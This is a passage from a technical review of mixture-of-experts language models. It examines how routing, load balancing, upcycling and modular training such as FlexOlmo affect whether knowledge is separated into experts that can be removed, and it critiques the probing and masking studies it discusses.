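Chaudhari and colleagues call an expert specialised if the router sends it certain features and it represents them with little overlap. They found that specialisation depends heavily on the router's initial values. In one test, they set these values so that each of four experts received five of 20 features. When the first expert started with the five most important features, it came to represent four of them cleanly, and the other experts represented none cleanly. When they shuffled the features among the experts, each expert cleanly represented only the most important of its initial features.

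Separation was weaker with ordinary random starting values. Across 100 networks of ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly, compared with 335 when the networks began with assigned features. With random values, another 387 experts had one clean feature. When that feature was present along with others, the router picked its expert 18% of the time, compared with an average of 10%. In a separate test where it was the only feature present, the router picked its expert 67% of the time.

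The specialist received 18% of the inputs that contained the feature. These networks run only one expert at a time, so other experts processed the remaining 82%. Deleting the specialist to remove knowledge would not change how the network handles those inputs.

The features in this study's toy data also occur independently of one another, whereas in real text, words on the same subject, such as "enzyme" and "protein", tend to occur together. So although the study shows that routing can reduce overlap between features, it can't show whether related features would end up in the same expert.

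A construction in the paper's appendix shows that a network can avoid superposition without keeping each feature in a separate expert. If no input has more than $m$ features present at once, the network can avoid superposition by having one expert for every possible set of $m$ features. With 20 features and $m = 5$, that takes $\binom{20}{5} = 15{,}504$ experts. Each feature appears in $\binom{19}{4} = 3{,}876$ of them, so removing one feature means changing a quarter of the experts.

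### Reading a concept from one neuron

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same effect in real language models. They compared six MoE models with six dense ones using k-sparse probing, which tests how few neurons it takes to recognise a concept. For each of 58 concepts, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They then ranked a component's neurons by the difference in average activity between examples and non-examples,

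$$a_j = \big|\,\text{average of } h_j \text{ on examples} - \text{average of } h_j \text{ on the rest}\,\big|,$$

and trained a simple classifier on the top $k$ neurons, with $k$ running from 1 to 64. If one neuron does as well as 64, the model has a neuron that tracks the concept. If the score climbs steadily with $k$, the concept is spread over many.

In the MoE models, one neuron was often nearly enough. The dense models did much worse with one neuron but partly caught up as $k$ grew. OLMoE, which has 1 billion active parameters, beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory with about the same total number of parameters. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts per token, did worse than MoE models with sparser routing. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, more than size, makes neurons less polysemantic.

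The 58 concepts are 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX documents, 20 features of program code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. None of them is a fact about the world, so the result concerns how a model represents the form of text. The model might organise facts differently.

A classifier that works with one neuron also doesn't prove that the neuron is monosemantic. If a neuron responded to both punctuation and enzyme names, it would still seem to respond only to punctuation, because hardly any of the negative examples for punctuation would be enzyme names.

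### The best of 1,024 experts against the best of 32 layers

The study's scoring method favours MoE models. For each concept and each $k$, Herbst and colleagues trained a classifier on every component and reported the best score. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its result is the best of 1,024 scores, compared with the best of 32 for OLMo-7B, which has 32 feed-forward blocks.

They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. In OLMoE, each expert receives one token in eight on average, or about 625 of the 5,000, and a quarter of those (about 156) formed its test set. Each block of OLMo-7B was tested on 1,250 tokens. Small test sets give noisy scores, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high by chance.

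A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If every component in both models had a true accuracy of 85%, with independent errors, the best of 32 blocks tested on 1,250 tokens would score about 87%. The best of 1,024 experts tested on 156 tokens would score about 93%, even though the two models are equally good. The true bias is probably smaller, because real experts differ in quality and only the best few have a realistic chance of getting the top score.

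The filter can also upset the balance between examples and non-examples. If an expert receives 60% of punctuation tokens and 5% of all others, it gets 1,500 examples and 125 non-examples from a balanced set of 5,000. A classifier that ignored the neurons and always answered "punctuation" would then have an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.67 on the balanced set. Picking the highest-scoring expert for each concept would tend to select experts like this one. The high score would be evidence that the router can recognise punctuation, but not much evidence about the expert's neurons.

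The gap between the models is widest when the classifier uses one neuron. A real difference between the models would explain this. An unbalanced test set would too, because if a classifier can score 0.96 without using any neurons, going from one neuron to 64 can add little. Luck alone doesn't easily explain it, because luck would raise the MoE model's scores at every $k$.

The trend with sparsity has the same problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, each tested on about 78 tokens per concept, while Mixtral has 256, each tested on about 312. Both biases should therefore be larger in Qwen3, which is the direction of the trend that Herbst and colleagues report.

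They acknowledge that the router has already acted as a first filter, but the paper and its appendices describe no correction for the number of attempts or for the changed balance. They could easily add both by choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another, and by reporting, for each expert, the score from always giving the same answer. Splitting every OLMo-7B block into 32 groups of neurons and testing each group on an equally small sample would also give the dense model as many chances at a high score.

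### Masking the most important neurons

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared the same two models, OLMoE and OLMo-7B, and concluded almost the opposite, that sparse routing leads a model to spread its knowledge more widely.

They scored neurons with a method called Gated-LPI, short for log-probability increase. In an expert, a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is its fixed vector multiplied by its activity and by the router's weight for that expert. Its importance for a target word $w$ is

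$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + \text{output}_v) - \log p(w \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the hidden state without the contribution. If adding it raises the probability of "Astana" from 0.10 to 0.15, the neuron scores $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A neuron with the same vector in an expert with half the routing weight would contribute half as much and score less. They applied the same score to parts of attention heads.

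Wang and colleagues used 906 short prompts on 12 relations, including capitals, the colours inside fruits and the first letters of words. They masked the most important components and measured how often the right answer was still among the model's ten most likely next words.

| | OLMoE | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 16 | 32 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 1,048,576 | 352,256 |
| Feed-forward neurons running per token | 131,072 | 352,256 |
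| Attention heads | 256 | 1,024 |
| Training data (tokens) | 5.0 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Recall lost: most important head masked | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| Recall lost: ten most important heads masked | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Recall lost: top 1% of feed-forward neurons masked | 35.5% | 96.2% |

The neuron and head totals are calculated from the models' sizes. The differences in the last three rows are very large and all in the same direction.

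But the last row isn't a fair comparison. The top 1% is about 10,500 neurons in OLMoE and 3,500 in OLMo-7B. All 3,500 run on every token, whereas seven-eighths of OLMoE's experts are idle on any given token, and masking an idle neuron has no effect. If the important neurons were spread evenly over OLMoE's experts, only about 1,300 of them would run on a given token. The real number is probably higher, since important neurons should be more common in the experts that these prompts use. Still, if one ranking covers all 12 relations, many of the masked neurons would matter for questions about fruit but be idle for questions about capitals. Masking would then remove only some of the neurons each question needs, so separating knowledge by expert would make it look spread out on this test.

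The results for attention heads can't be explained this way, because every head runs on every token. Ten heads are also a larger share of OLMoE's total (3.9%) than of OLMo-7B's (1.0%), which should have made OLMoE look more fragile. This is the study's best evidence that OLMoE is the more robust model. However, all subjects share the attention heads, so the heads' robustness is weak evidence of how knowledge is divided among experts.

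Other differences between the models could matter. OLMoE was trained on twice as much text, and a greater share of it was code and mathematics. Wang and colleagues name this data mix as a possible confounder. It could affect the probing study too, since 32 of its 58 concepts come from code and LaTeX. OLMo-7B is twice as deep, so damage in an early layer passes through more layers before it reaches the output.

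The near-total loss in OLMo-7B also looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of facts. In the earlier example, disabling three "super experts" was enough to ruin Qwen3-30B-A3B, because they controlled how the whole model used attention. If OLMo-7B's top 1% includes neurons with a similar role, masking them would ruin its answers even if they stored nothing about capitals or fruit. Masking a random 1% of neurons and measuring perplexity on ordinary text would help to rule this out, but the study reports neither.

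### A stable core during training

Wang and colleagues also compared successive saved copies of both models between 100,000 and 600,000 training steps. They measured the overlap between the most important 1% of feed-forward neurons in each copy and in the next, dividing shared neurons by distinct neurons. The overlap averaged 25.3% in OLMoE and 6.1% in OLMo-7B, so about 40% of OLMoE's top neurons stayed in the top 1% from one copy to the next, compared with 11 or 12% of OLMo-7B's. In OLMoE, the 1% of neurons that gained the most importance at each step accounted for 49% of the total gain, against 26% in OLMo-7B.

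They see this stable core as the source of OLMoE's robustness, but the two findings seem to conflict. If a model's importance is concentrated in 1% of its neurons, masking those neurons should do more damage. Idle experts could explain this, since the core might consist of several smaller cores that run on different prompts. It could equally be a single core that helps with all 12 relations. To tell which, the researchers would need to rank the neurons for each relation separately and compare the lists.

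Stability also showed the opposite pattern in the older 2023 comparison, where Zhang and colleagues found that the division into functional groups settled more slowly in Switch Transformer than in T5. They suggested that training is harder because an expert learns nothing from tokens it doesn't run on. The studies measure different things in very different models, so neither refutes the other, but on this evidence early stability can't be a general property of routing.

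### Clean neurons with several copies

The two studies of OLMoE and OLMo-7B seem to disagree. One finds that concepts are concentrated in single neurons, and the other finds that knowledge is widely distributed. Even if neither study were flawed, they could both be right, because a concept can be read from a single neuron without the model depending on that neuron.

Suppose that "Astana" gets a score of 6 from the rest of the model, and that four neurons in different experts each add 2 whenever the next word should be Kazakhstan's capital. Its total is 14, and the next-best word scores 11. Each neuron responds to nothing else, so a probe would identify the fact perfectly from any one of them. But masking one neuron still leaves "Astana" ahead by 12 to 11, so the answer doesn't change. Masking two lowers its score to 10, and the model gets the answer wrong.

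A dense model could have the reverse arrangement, in which one neuron adds 8 for "Astana" but also responds to chess openings and tax forms. In a probe, the neuron would be a poor guide to the fact because it is active on so much else, but masking it would remove the answer and do some damage to chess and tax as well.

The first arrangement is better for someone who wants to remove the fact, provided they find enough of the copies. They can mask all four neurons without affecting anything else. Deleting the four whole experts would lose this advantage, because it would also remove everything else in those experts.

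Neither study measures exclusivity, since neither reports whether masking the neurons for one relation damages the others. The overlaps Dai and colleagues found in BERT come closest, but BERT is a dense model. A proper comparison would involve training a dense and an MoE model on the same text, finding the neurons each one needs for capitals, masking enough of them to reduce both models' accuracy on capitals equally, and then testing what each model still knows about fruit. If the MoE model lost less of its knowledge of fruit, the difference would be due to routing.

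### How much a model can store

Other research measures how much knowledge a model can store, however that knowledge is arranged. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an answer, such as the USA, its capital and Washington D.C. They measured how many bits of information the models had learned. If a capital could be any of 1,024 equally likely cities, knowing the right one counts as 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

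They found that models can store at most about 2 bits per parameter, even when the parameters are kept at lower precision. At that rate, those 10 bits need five parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined contain.

An MoE model's estimated capacity depends heavily on which parameters are counted. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion of them on any one token. At two bits per parameter, it could store 14 billion bits if all of them count, or 2.6 billion if only the active ones do. *Physics of Language Models* includes MoE sparsity among the factors that affect capacity, so the two-bit figure for dense models may not apply exactly.

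In the DeepSeekMoE experiments described earlier, a comparison model that ran all 16 of its full-sized experts on every token recalled no more trivia than the sparse model. This suggests that total size matters more than active size for recalling facts. The result comes from only one test on small models, but it is consistent with the idea that facts can be stored in experts that are idle most of the time.

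Capacity is a poor guide to isolation. The same two models had practically identical recall, even though one sent different tokens to different experts and the other sent every token through all of them. Similarly, an encyclopaedia holds as much arranged alphabetically as it does arranged by subject, but removing the biology from the alphabetical one would mean cutting pages from every volume.

In one of the capacity results, Allen-Zhu and Li found that putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of each training text greatly increased how much knowledge a model stored, because the model learned which sites were rich in facts and prioritized them. This affects which knowledge a model stores, but the model can still store all of it in the same parameters.

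## How training settings change the separation between experts

Two models with the same design can divide work between their experts quite differently if developers trained them differently. This probably explains some of the disagreement about expert specialisation. Studies of Mixtral, for example, found almost no division by subject, while studies of OLMoE found a good deal. Training can't explain all of it, because researchers who disagree have also studied the same models, including OLMoE. But a few training settings matter a lot, including how much text developers consider at a time when they balance the load between experts.

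### Balancing a batch of one subject

A common form of the load-balancing penalty is

$$L = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of a batch's tokens that the router sends to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability it gives that expert. Large models train on many processors at once, each with a small batch of a few texts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, pointed out that most training software calculates the penalty on each small batch separately. Since developers often fill a small batch from a single source, the router then has to spread even a batch of pure code over all the experts.

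Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router picks one per token with probability near 1. One processor has a batch of only code, and the router sends half of it to expert 1 and half to expert 2. Then $f$ and $P$ are both about $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$, and the penalty is about $4 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 2$, compared with 1 for an even split. Training can lower the penalty only through the probabilities, because the fractions $f_i$ change in jumps. With $f$ fixed, the penalty is $2(P_1 + P_2)$, so training moves probability from experts 1 and 2 to experts 3 and 4, even if experts 3 and 4 are bad at code.

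Now suppose a second processor has a batch of legal text, which the router splits between experts 3 and 4. If the processors pool their counts, every expert has a share of 0.25. The penalty on the code batch becomes $4 \times 0.25 \times (P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + P_4)$, which is always 1 because the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty therefore no longer pushes the router to spread the code across experts.

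Pooling requires little communication because the processors exchange only one number per expert. Qiu and colleagues trained models with both kinds of balancing. The table gives the number of sequences (4,096 tokens each) that they balanced together. For the largest model, they also added up counts over successive steps to imitate a larger batch.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU |
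|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6% → 43.5% |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0% → 49.8% |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0% → 60.8% |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0% → 57.3% |

Perplexity fell by between 1.4% and 3.0%. In the smallest model, balancing over 8 sequences instead of 2 helped more than running six experts per token instead of four.

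Routing changed more visibly. With small-batch balancing, no expert ran on more than 15% of the tokens in code, maths or English literature. With global balancing, many experts ran on more than 20% of the maths tokens, though an even split would have given each less than 7%. Chinese law, Chinese literature and general Chinese text shared many of their busiest experts, and few of these were among the busiest for code. Someone counting routing decisions could therefore conclude that experts specialise by subject only in the globally balanced version of a model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that small-batch balancing partly explains why earlier studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing depended only on the token.

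These counts measure selectivity, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test specialisation more rigorously. Chinese and code also differ in nearly all their tokens, so the experts could be separating vocabulary.

### Why the larger batch helps

A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of how often each expert runs, which could explain the improvement. To check, Qiu and colleagues calculated the counts from a random sample of the global batch, with only as many tokens as a small batch. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole global batch, so the improvement came from the variety of the text rather than the amount.

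Weakening the small-batch penalty didn't have the same effect. Cutting its weight to a half or an eighth left perplexity at about 8.16. Removing the penalty doesn't work either. In a test with OLMoE, nearly all tokens in the first layer went to one expert at first and later to two, while the rest stayed almost unused.

The alternative method, adjusting a bias for each expert, has the same weakness. Perplexity was 8.521 when the biases were based on 4 sequences and 8.080 when they were based on 512. Knowing that a developer used biases instead of a penalty is therefore little help in judging how freely subjects could separate into different experts.

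The size of the benefit is uncertain. *Function Over Form* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared local and global balancing in a model with 4.8 billion parameters and the same batch sizes, 4 and 512. Perplexity fell by only 0.05%, from 8.4650 to 8.4604, though scores on all six benchmarks rose slightly. The two groups used different training data, test text and routers. Pooling would also have helped less if He and colleagues' small batches already mixed subjects, but they don't describe how they filled the batches.

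Global balancing also slowed the training of Qiu and colleagues' largest model by 5.8%, mostly because a batch on one subject overloads a few experts. Adding back a weak small-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some local balancing, and many models may fall between fully local and fully global balancing.

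### Ignoring what hidden states share

In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues offer a possible mathematical explanation. They write each token's hidden state as

$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the part that all the tokens share and the $\xi_i$ are independent deviations that average to zero. Their Proposition 2 doesn't use the penalty $N\sum_i f_i P_i$ but a simplified one, the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and an even split. A router that comes close to minimising it must satisfy $P\mu \approx c\mathbf{1}$, where $P$ is the router's matrix and $c$ is a single number. The shared part then adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it has no influence on which experts run.

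The proof assumes that all the scores are small. For small scores $z$, with mean $\bar z$, the softmax is approximately $\frac{1}{N}(\mathbf{1} + z - \bar z\mathbf{1})$. Averaging over the tokens removes the deviations and leaves

$$L_{\text{bal}} \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\,\|P\mu - c\mathbf{1}\|^2,$$

with $c$ the average entry of $P\mu$. If the shared part gives four experts scores of 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2, their average probabilities are about 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and the penalty is 0.005. It reaches zero only when the four scores are equal.

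In a batch of only code, the features that mark text as code are part of the shared component $\mu$, so balancing trains the router to ignore them. In a mixed batch, those features vary between tokens, so they are mostly in the deviations, which the router can still use. Wang and colleagues add that $\mu$ changes from one small batch to the next, which makes it harder for the router to find informative directions.

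The assumption of small scores is strong, because a router that clearly favors some experts has large differences between its scores. When scores are large, the load can be even while the shared part still affects the scores. For example, suppose a router with two experts scores expert 1 higher than expert 2 by 6 on a quarter of the tokens and lower by 0.7 on the rest. Expert 1's average probability is $0.25 \times 0.998 + 0.75 \times 0.33 \approx 0.50$, yet its score is higher by almost 1 on average. The proposition also assumes that the router is trained only to balance the load. In practice it is also trained to help predict the next word, so Wang and colleagues expect it to give shared directions less weight, but not zero weight.

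They looked for this effect in finished models. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens' hidden states became more alike with depth, but after layer 11 their routing scores did not, and the router responded less to the direction that the hidden states shared most. They found no such suppression in Trinity-Mini-Base. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with a balancing penalty, while Trinity's developers used biases, which could in principle cancel the shared part without changing $P$, as biases of −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2 would in the four-expert example.

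But the models were also trained with different optimisers, the rules that turn errors into changes to the parameters. Trinity used Muon and gpt-oss-20b used AdamW. Trinity's hidden states didn't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the optimiser, design and training data. A second pair, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, shares an architecture, but again one model combines AdamW with a penalty and the other Muon with biases. Separating the effects of optimiser and balancing method would require training four otherwise identical models, one for each combination.

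### Experts that start as copies

Some developers build an MoE model from a trained dense one, a method called upcycling that saves much of the training compute. In the recipe from *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), every expert starts as a copy of the dense model's feed-forward block, and only the router is new. The copies gradually diverge as the router sends them different tokens.

If every expert starts out computing the same function $E$ and the routing weights add up to 1, the layer's output is $\sum_i g_i E(x) = E(x)$, as in the dense model, whichever experts the router chooses. Prediction error therefore does not initially push the router toward any particular expert.

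A well-trained starting model can make it harder for the copies to diverge. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that the longer the dense model had trained, the more slowly the upcycled model improved. The proposed explanation is that each copy is already close to the best weights for a dense model, so it gains little by changing.

To test upcycling, OLMoE's developers copied a dense model with 1 billion parameters, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into eight experts per layer, and trained the result on another 610 billion tokens. An MoE model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and had overtaken it by about 600 billion. The developers trained OLMoE from scratch, partly because upcycling would also have tied them to some of the dense model's settings.

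Wang and colleagues agree with the OLMoE paper that upcycling probably explains Mixtral's weak specialisation. This is still a guess, because Mistral has published little about how it trained Mixtral, and the idea that it started from a dense Mistral model rests on reports by others. Small-batch balancing or Mixtral's use of only eight large experts per layer could also explain the weak specialisation. OLMoE's own comparison measured performance, so it doesn't show how upcycling affects routing.

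Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) compared both in *Drop-Upcycling*, training models with eight experts per layer on 500 billion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Their method copies the dense block but resets half of each expert's neurons to random values, choosing a different half for each expert. The dense model they started from scored 32.5.

| Starting point | Average score on 12 tests | Routing |
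|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 34.5 | Different experts for Japanese, English and code |
| Identical copies | 37.4 | Two experts per layer do nearly all the work |
| Copies with half the neurons reset | 40.3 | Different experts for Japanese, English and code |

Use of the copied experts became uneven when the researchers balanced load over the whole model at once. Balancing each layer separately brought the other experts into use but hardly changed the loss or the scores, which suggests that those extra copies contributed little.

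These results fit the idea that experts that start as identical copies are slow to specialise, but they also show that a model can do well without specialised experts. The copied model outscored the one with random weights, despite its less specialised routing, because it started with what the dense model had learned from 1 trillion tokens. Resetting half the neurons kept much of that advantage and made the experts different from the beginning.

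In an experiment in *Skywork-MoE* (2024), experts that started from versions of a dense model specialised in different subjects had only a small advantage over experts that started from identical copies. The difference in loss had shrunk to less than 0.01 after 90 billion tokens.

### How early routing settles

OLMoE's developers measured how soon the router reaches its final choices. Their measure, router saturation, is

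$$\text{saturation}(t) = \text{average over tokens of } \frac{|S_t \cap S_T|}{k},$$

where $S_t$ is the set of $k$ experts that the router picks for a token at step $t$ and $S_T$ is the set it picks at the end of training. If five of a token's eight experts are the same at both points, that token counts as 5/8. Random choice would give 12.5%.

Saturation had reached about 60% in some layers after only 1% of training, and up to about 80% after 40% of training. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. The highest-scoring expert also took longer to settle. These figures describe only the router's choices, and an expert can keep learning long after the router has stopped changing which tokens it sends there.

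If routing settles early, the balancing method should matter most at the start. Qiu and colleagues tested this by switching methods during a run of 100,000 steps.

| Sequences balanced together | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

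The model that switched to global balancing at step 10,000 used it for 90% of its training but gained only 54% of the full benefit. In the last row, switching to small-batch balancing halfway through training removed about 95% of the benefit, so the router can still change a lot when forced to. Separation therefore seems hard to add after early training, even though a later change in balancing can still remove it.

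Ordinary fine-tuning has less effect on the router. OLMoE's pattern of expert use stayed about the same when the model was trained to follow instructions with the balancing penalty removed.

### Rewarding experts for being different

Looser balancing only permits subjects to separate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, added a loss that rewards it. They label each training text with a domain and average the router's probabilities over all the text in each domain $j$, which gives a distribution $\bar p_j$ over the experts. The new loss is

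$$L_{\text{ED}} = \text{average over pairs of domains of } -\log\big(D_{\text{JS}}(\bar p_j, \bar p_k) + \epsilon\big),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure of difference that Herbst and colleagues used to score narrow experts, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The loss is largest when two domains use the experts in exactly the same way.

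Li and colleagues prove that the total diversity of routing is the sum of its diversity between domains and within them. Suppose a layer has four equally used experts and receives equal amounts of code and law, and the router picks one expert with certainty. Total diversity is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If both subjects use all four experts evenly, all 2 bits are within domains. If code uses experts 1 and 2 and law uses experts 3 and 4, 1 bit is between domains and 1 bit is within them. Global balancing does not distinguish between these arrangements, while the new loss favours the second.

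The models trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 40% were English, 40% Chinese and 20% maths. One set of labels had these three classes, and another split the English and Chinese text into 24 topics each, which made 49 classes including maths.

| Total parameters | Average score, no extra loss | 3 classes | 49 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 34.13 | 33.98 | 34.91 |
| 8 billion | 35.10 | 35.54 | 35.77 |
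| 15 billion | 35.59 | 36.34 | 36.65 |

Li and colleagues also report a lower language-modelling loss at every model size. The gains on the tests are small and uneven. In the largest model, half of the improvement with 49 classes comes from one of the seven tests, a set of hard science questions, while the MMLU score stays at 33.2%.

To measure specialisation, they shuffled the rows of the router's matrix in one layer at a time, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. Perplexity usually rose more in the models trained with the extra loss, and by far the most in layer 4 of the 49-class model. The experts in that layer were therefore harder to interchange, but this doesn't show that they held separate knowledge, because experts for brackets and verbs would be hard to interchange too. Charts of routing in the same layer also showed less overlap between English, Chinese and maths, which is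 what the loss rewards. For removing knowledge, it would be more relevant to know whether the 24 English topics ended up in separate experts. A direct test would be to silence the experts that one topic uses most and test the model on the other 23.

Other losses are designed to make experts differ without using labels. One, from He and colleagues, penalises pairs of experts that receive too many of the same tokens. Since every token goes to exactly $k$ of $N$ experts, the total difference over all pairs is fixed, and the loss can only spread it more evenly among them. In their smaller model, perplexity was 8.4433 with the best version of this loss and 8.4604 with global balancing. Some of that small gain may come from looser balancing, because they dropped the usual balancing penalty and their loss doesn't require experts to be used strictly equally.

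The worst perplexity in these experiments, 8.4664, came from a loss that pushes the rows of the router's matrix towards right angles. Rows at right angles can still point in directions that hidden states hardly use, in which case they give the router little information about the text. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (2025) similarly objects that forcing experts' outputs to be at right angles isn't the same as making the experts specialised.

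Such losses may also have some effect after pre-training. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B with two extra losses. The MMLU average rose from 79.0% to 79.9%, but the humanities score fell from 75.9% to 75.4%.

### Whether separation is what helps

Global balancing improves both separation and prediction, but the separation may not cause the better prediction. Small-batch balancing forces the router to send some tokens to experts that suit them badly. Removing that constraint should improve prediction even if the better choices depend on grammar or formatting rather than subject, so the division by subject could be a side effect. The upcycled models also show that other advantages can easily outweigh any benefit from separation.

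Li and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it adds a constraint instead of removing one. An extra term in the objective usually makes a model slightly worse at its main task, since training has to compromise between the two. Here prediction improved, which is a reason to think dividing text by domain is useful in itself. The 49-class labels also did better than the 3-class labels at all three sizes, as we would expect if the content of the labels mattered.

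The benefit could still come from something more general, such as stopping experts from becoming too alike early in training. A good control would give each text a random label from 1 to 49 and train with the same loss. Random groups of texts have nearly the same average content, so the router would have little basis for separating them. If prediction improved anyway, dividing texts by subject would not be the reason.

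## Models trained so that knowledge can be taken out with a module

Training losses that push experts apart make it more likely that biology and law will use different experts, but a biology text can still change the attention blocks, the shared experts and the experts used for law. Some researchers therefore argue that anyone who wants removable knowledge has to decide before training which parameters may learn from which text. If only one module ever learns from a collection of text, deleting that module removes everything the collection taught the model, without a search for where that knowledge is stored.

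To be useful, deleting the module must remove the knowledge and leave the rest of the model working. Training can easily achieve only the first, because other parts of the model may come to depend on the module's output.

### One expert for each collection

*DEMix Layers* (2021) describes an early version, in which each domain of text has its own expert in every layer. A text's domain label determines which expert learns from it. Developers can later add an expert for a new domain or remove one for an unwanted domain. But all the domains train the same attention blocks, so removing an expert leaves behind whatever those blocks learned from that domain's text.

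In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), developers make several copies of one language model, train each copy entirely separately on a different subject, and then combine the copies into a single MoE model. The copies' feed-forward blocks become the experts, while the developers average the attention blocks. They then train the combined model further on all the subjects. The averaging and the further training both mix the subjects, so removing an expert no longer guarantees removing what the model learned from that expert's training text.

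Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a model without either step. They wanted organisations with private text, such as hospitals or publishers, to contribute to a shared model without handing over the text, and to be able to withdraw later. They began with a public model of 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then does the following:

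1. The owner copies the public model's feed-forward blocks, which gives every layer two experts, the public one and a copy.
2. The owner freezes the public expert and the attention blocks, so that training can change only the copy and its row of the router's matrix.
3. The owner trains these on the private text, for 50 billion tokens in the experiments.

To merge the contributions, the developers put all the experts side by side and stack their router rows into one matrix. The experts work together reasonably well even though they were trained separately, because every owner trained against the same frozen public model. When Shi and colleagues left out this training against a shared model, the average score on 24 tests fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

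To withdraw a collection, the developers delete its expert and its router row. No other parameter was trained on that text, so its removal is guaranteed regardless of how the router behaves.

An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly. Shi and colleagues can tune the merged router on public texts that resemble each owner's private text, which they pick with a classifier trained on public and private text. The tuning adjusts all the router rows together, so after an owner withdraws, the remaining rows still reflect which public texts the classifier picked. Skipping the step keeps the guarantee strict but lowers the average score from 47.8 to 46.7.

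### What withdrawal takes away

The full model combines the public expert with seven others and has 37 billion parameters. The table compares it with the public model and with ordinary dense models, each of which Shi and colleagues trained further on one collection.

| Test | Public model | Trained further on the matching collection | All eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a news story | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
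| Continuing a poem | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Writing code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |

Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the news expert. The model became worse at continuing news stories and changed little on the other tests, as functional isolation requires. But news is a weak test, because the public model scored 76.0 without ever training on the news collection, so removing the expert could take little away. The scoring also covers journalistic quality, coherence and clarity, so a model could do well without knowing any of the events. Removing the maths expert would be more informative, because the public model scores only 8.2 on maths, and any ability left would have to come from the other experts.

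They also tested whether they could extract private text from the model. They gave it the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and counted how many it continued almost word for word in at least one of ten attempts. The rate was 0.7% with the maths expert included and 1.6% for the dense model trained further on maths. The public model had not been trained on these documents but still reproduced 0.1% of them, apparently because some openings allow only one sensible continuation.

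In a smaller comparison with four experts, Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo, whose experts are trained separately, against an MoE model trained on all the text at once. With the same text, the jointly trained model scored 51.5 and FlexOlmo scored 47.8, but the jointly trained model used about twice as much computation. When it was limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, and so to half as much text, it scored 46.3, below FlexOlmo.

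A practical limit is that each expert is as large as the feed-forward part of a whole model. *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes FlexMoRE, a Danish project that replaces most of the experts with low-rank adapters, which approximate a large matrix by multiplying two thin ones. A full matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072. The best version of FlexMoRE outperformed a model with full-sized experts while using less than a third of the parameters. Tasks that draw on facts needed lower ranks than tasks that require reasoning, which suggests that removable modules for factual knowledge could be small.

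*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends the approach to the later stages of training, where a model learns skills such as following instructions. Developers can replace one expert without retraining the others.

### Letting documents define the groups

All of these methods need someone to sort the text first. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, use only the boundaries between documents. They reason that the tokens of one document usually concern the same subject, so those tokens should share a small pool of experts. The pool for a document of $T$ tokens is

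$$\mathcal{D} = \text{the } d \text{ experts with the highest } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t,$$

where $p_t$ holds the router's probabilities for token $t$. During training, every token in the document must choose its experts from this pool.

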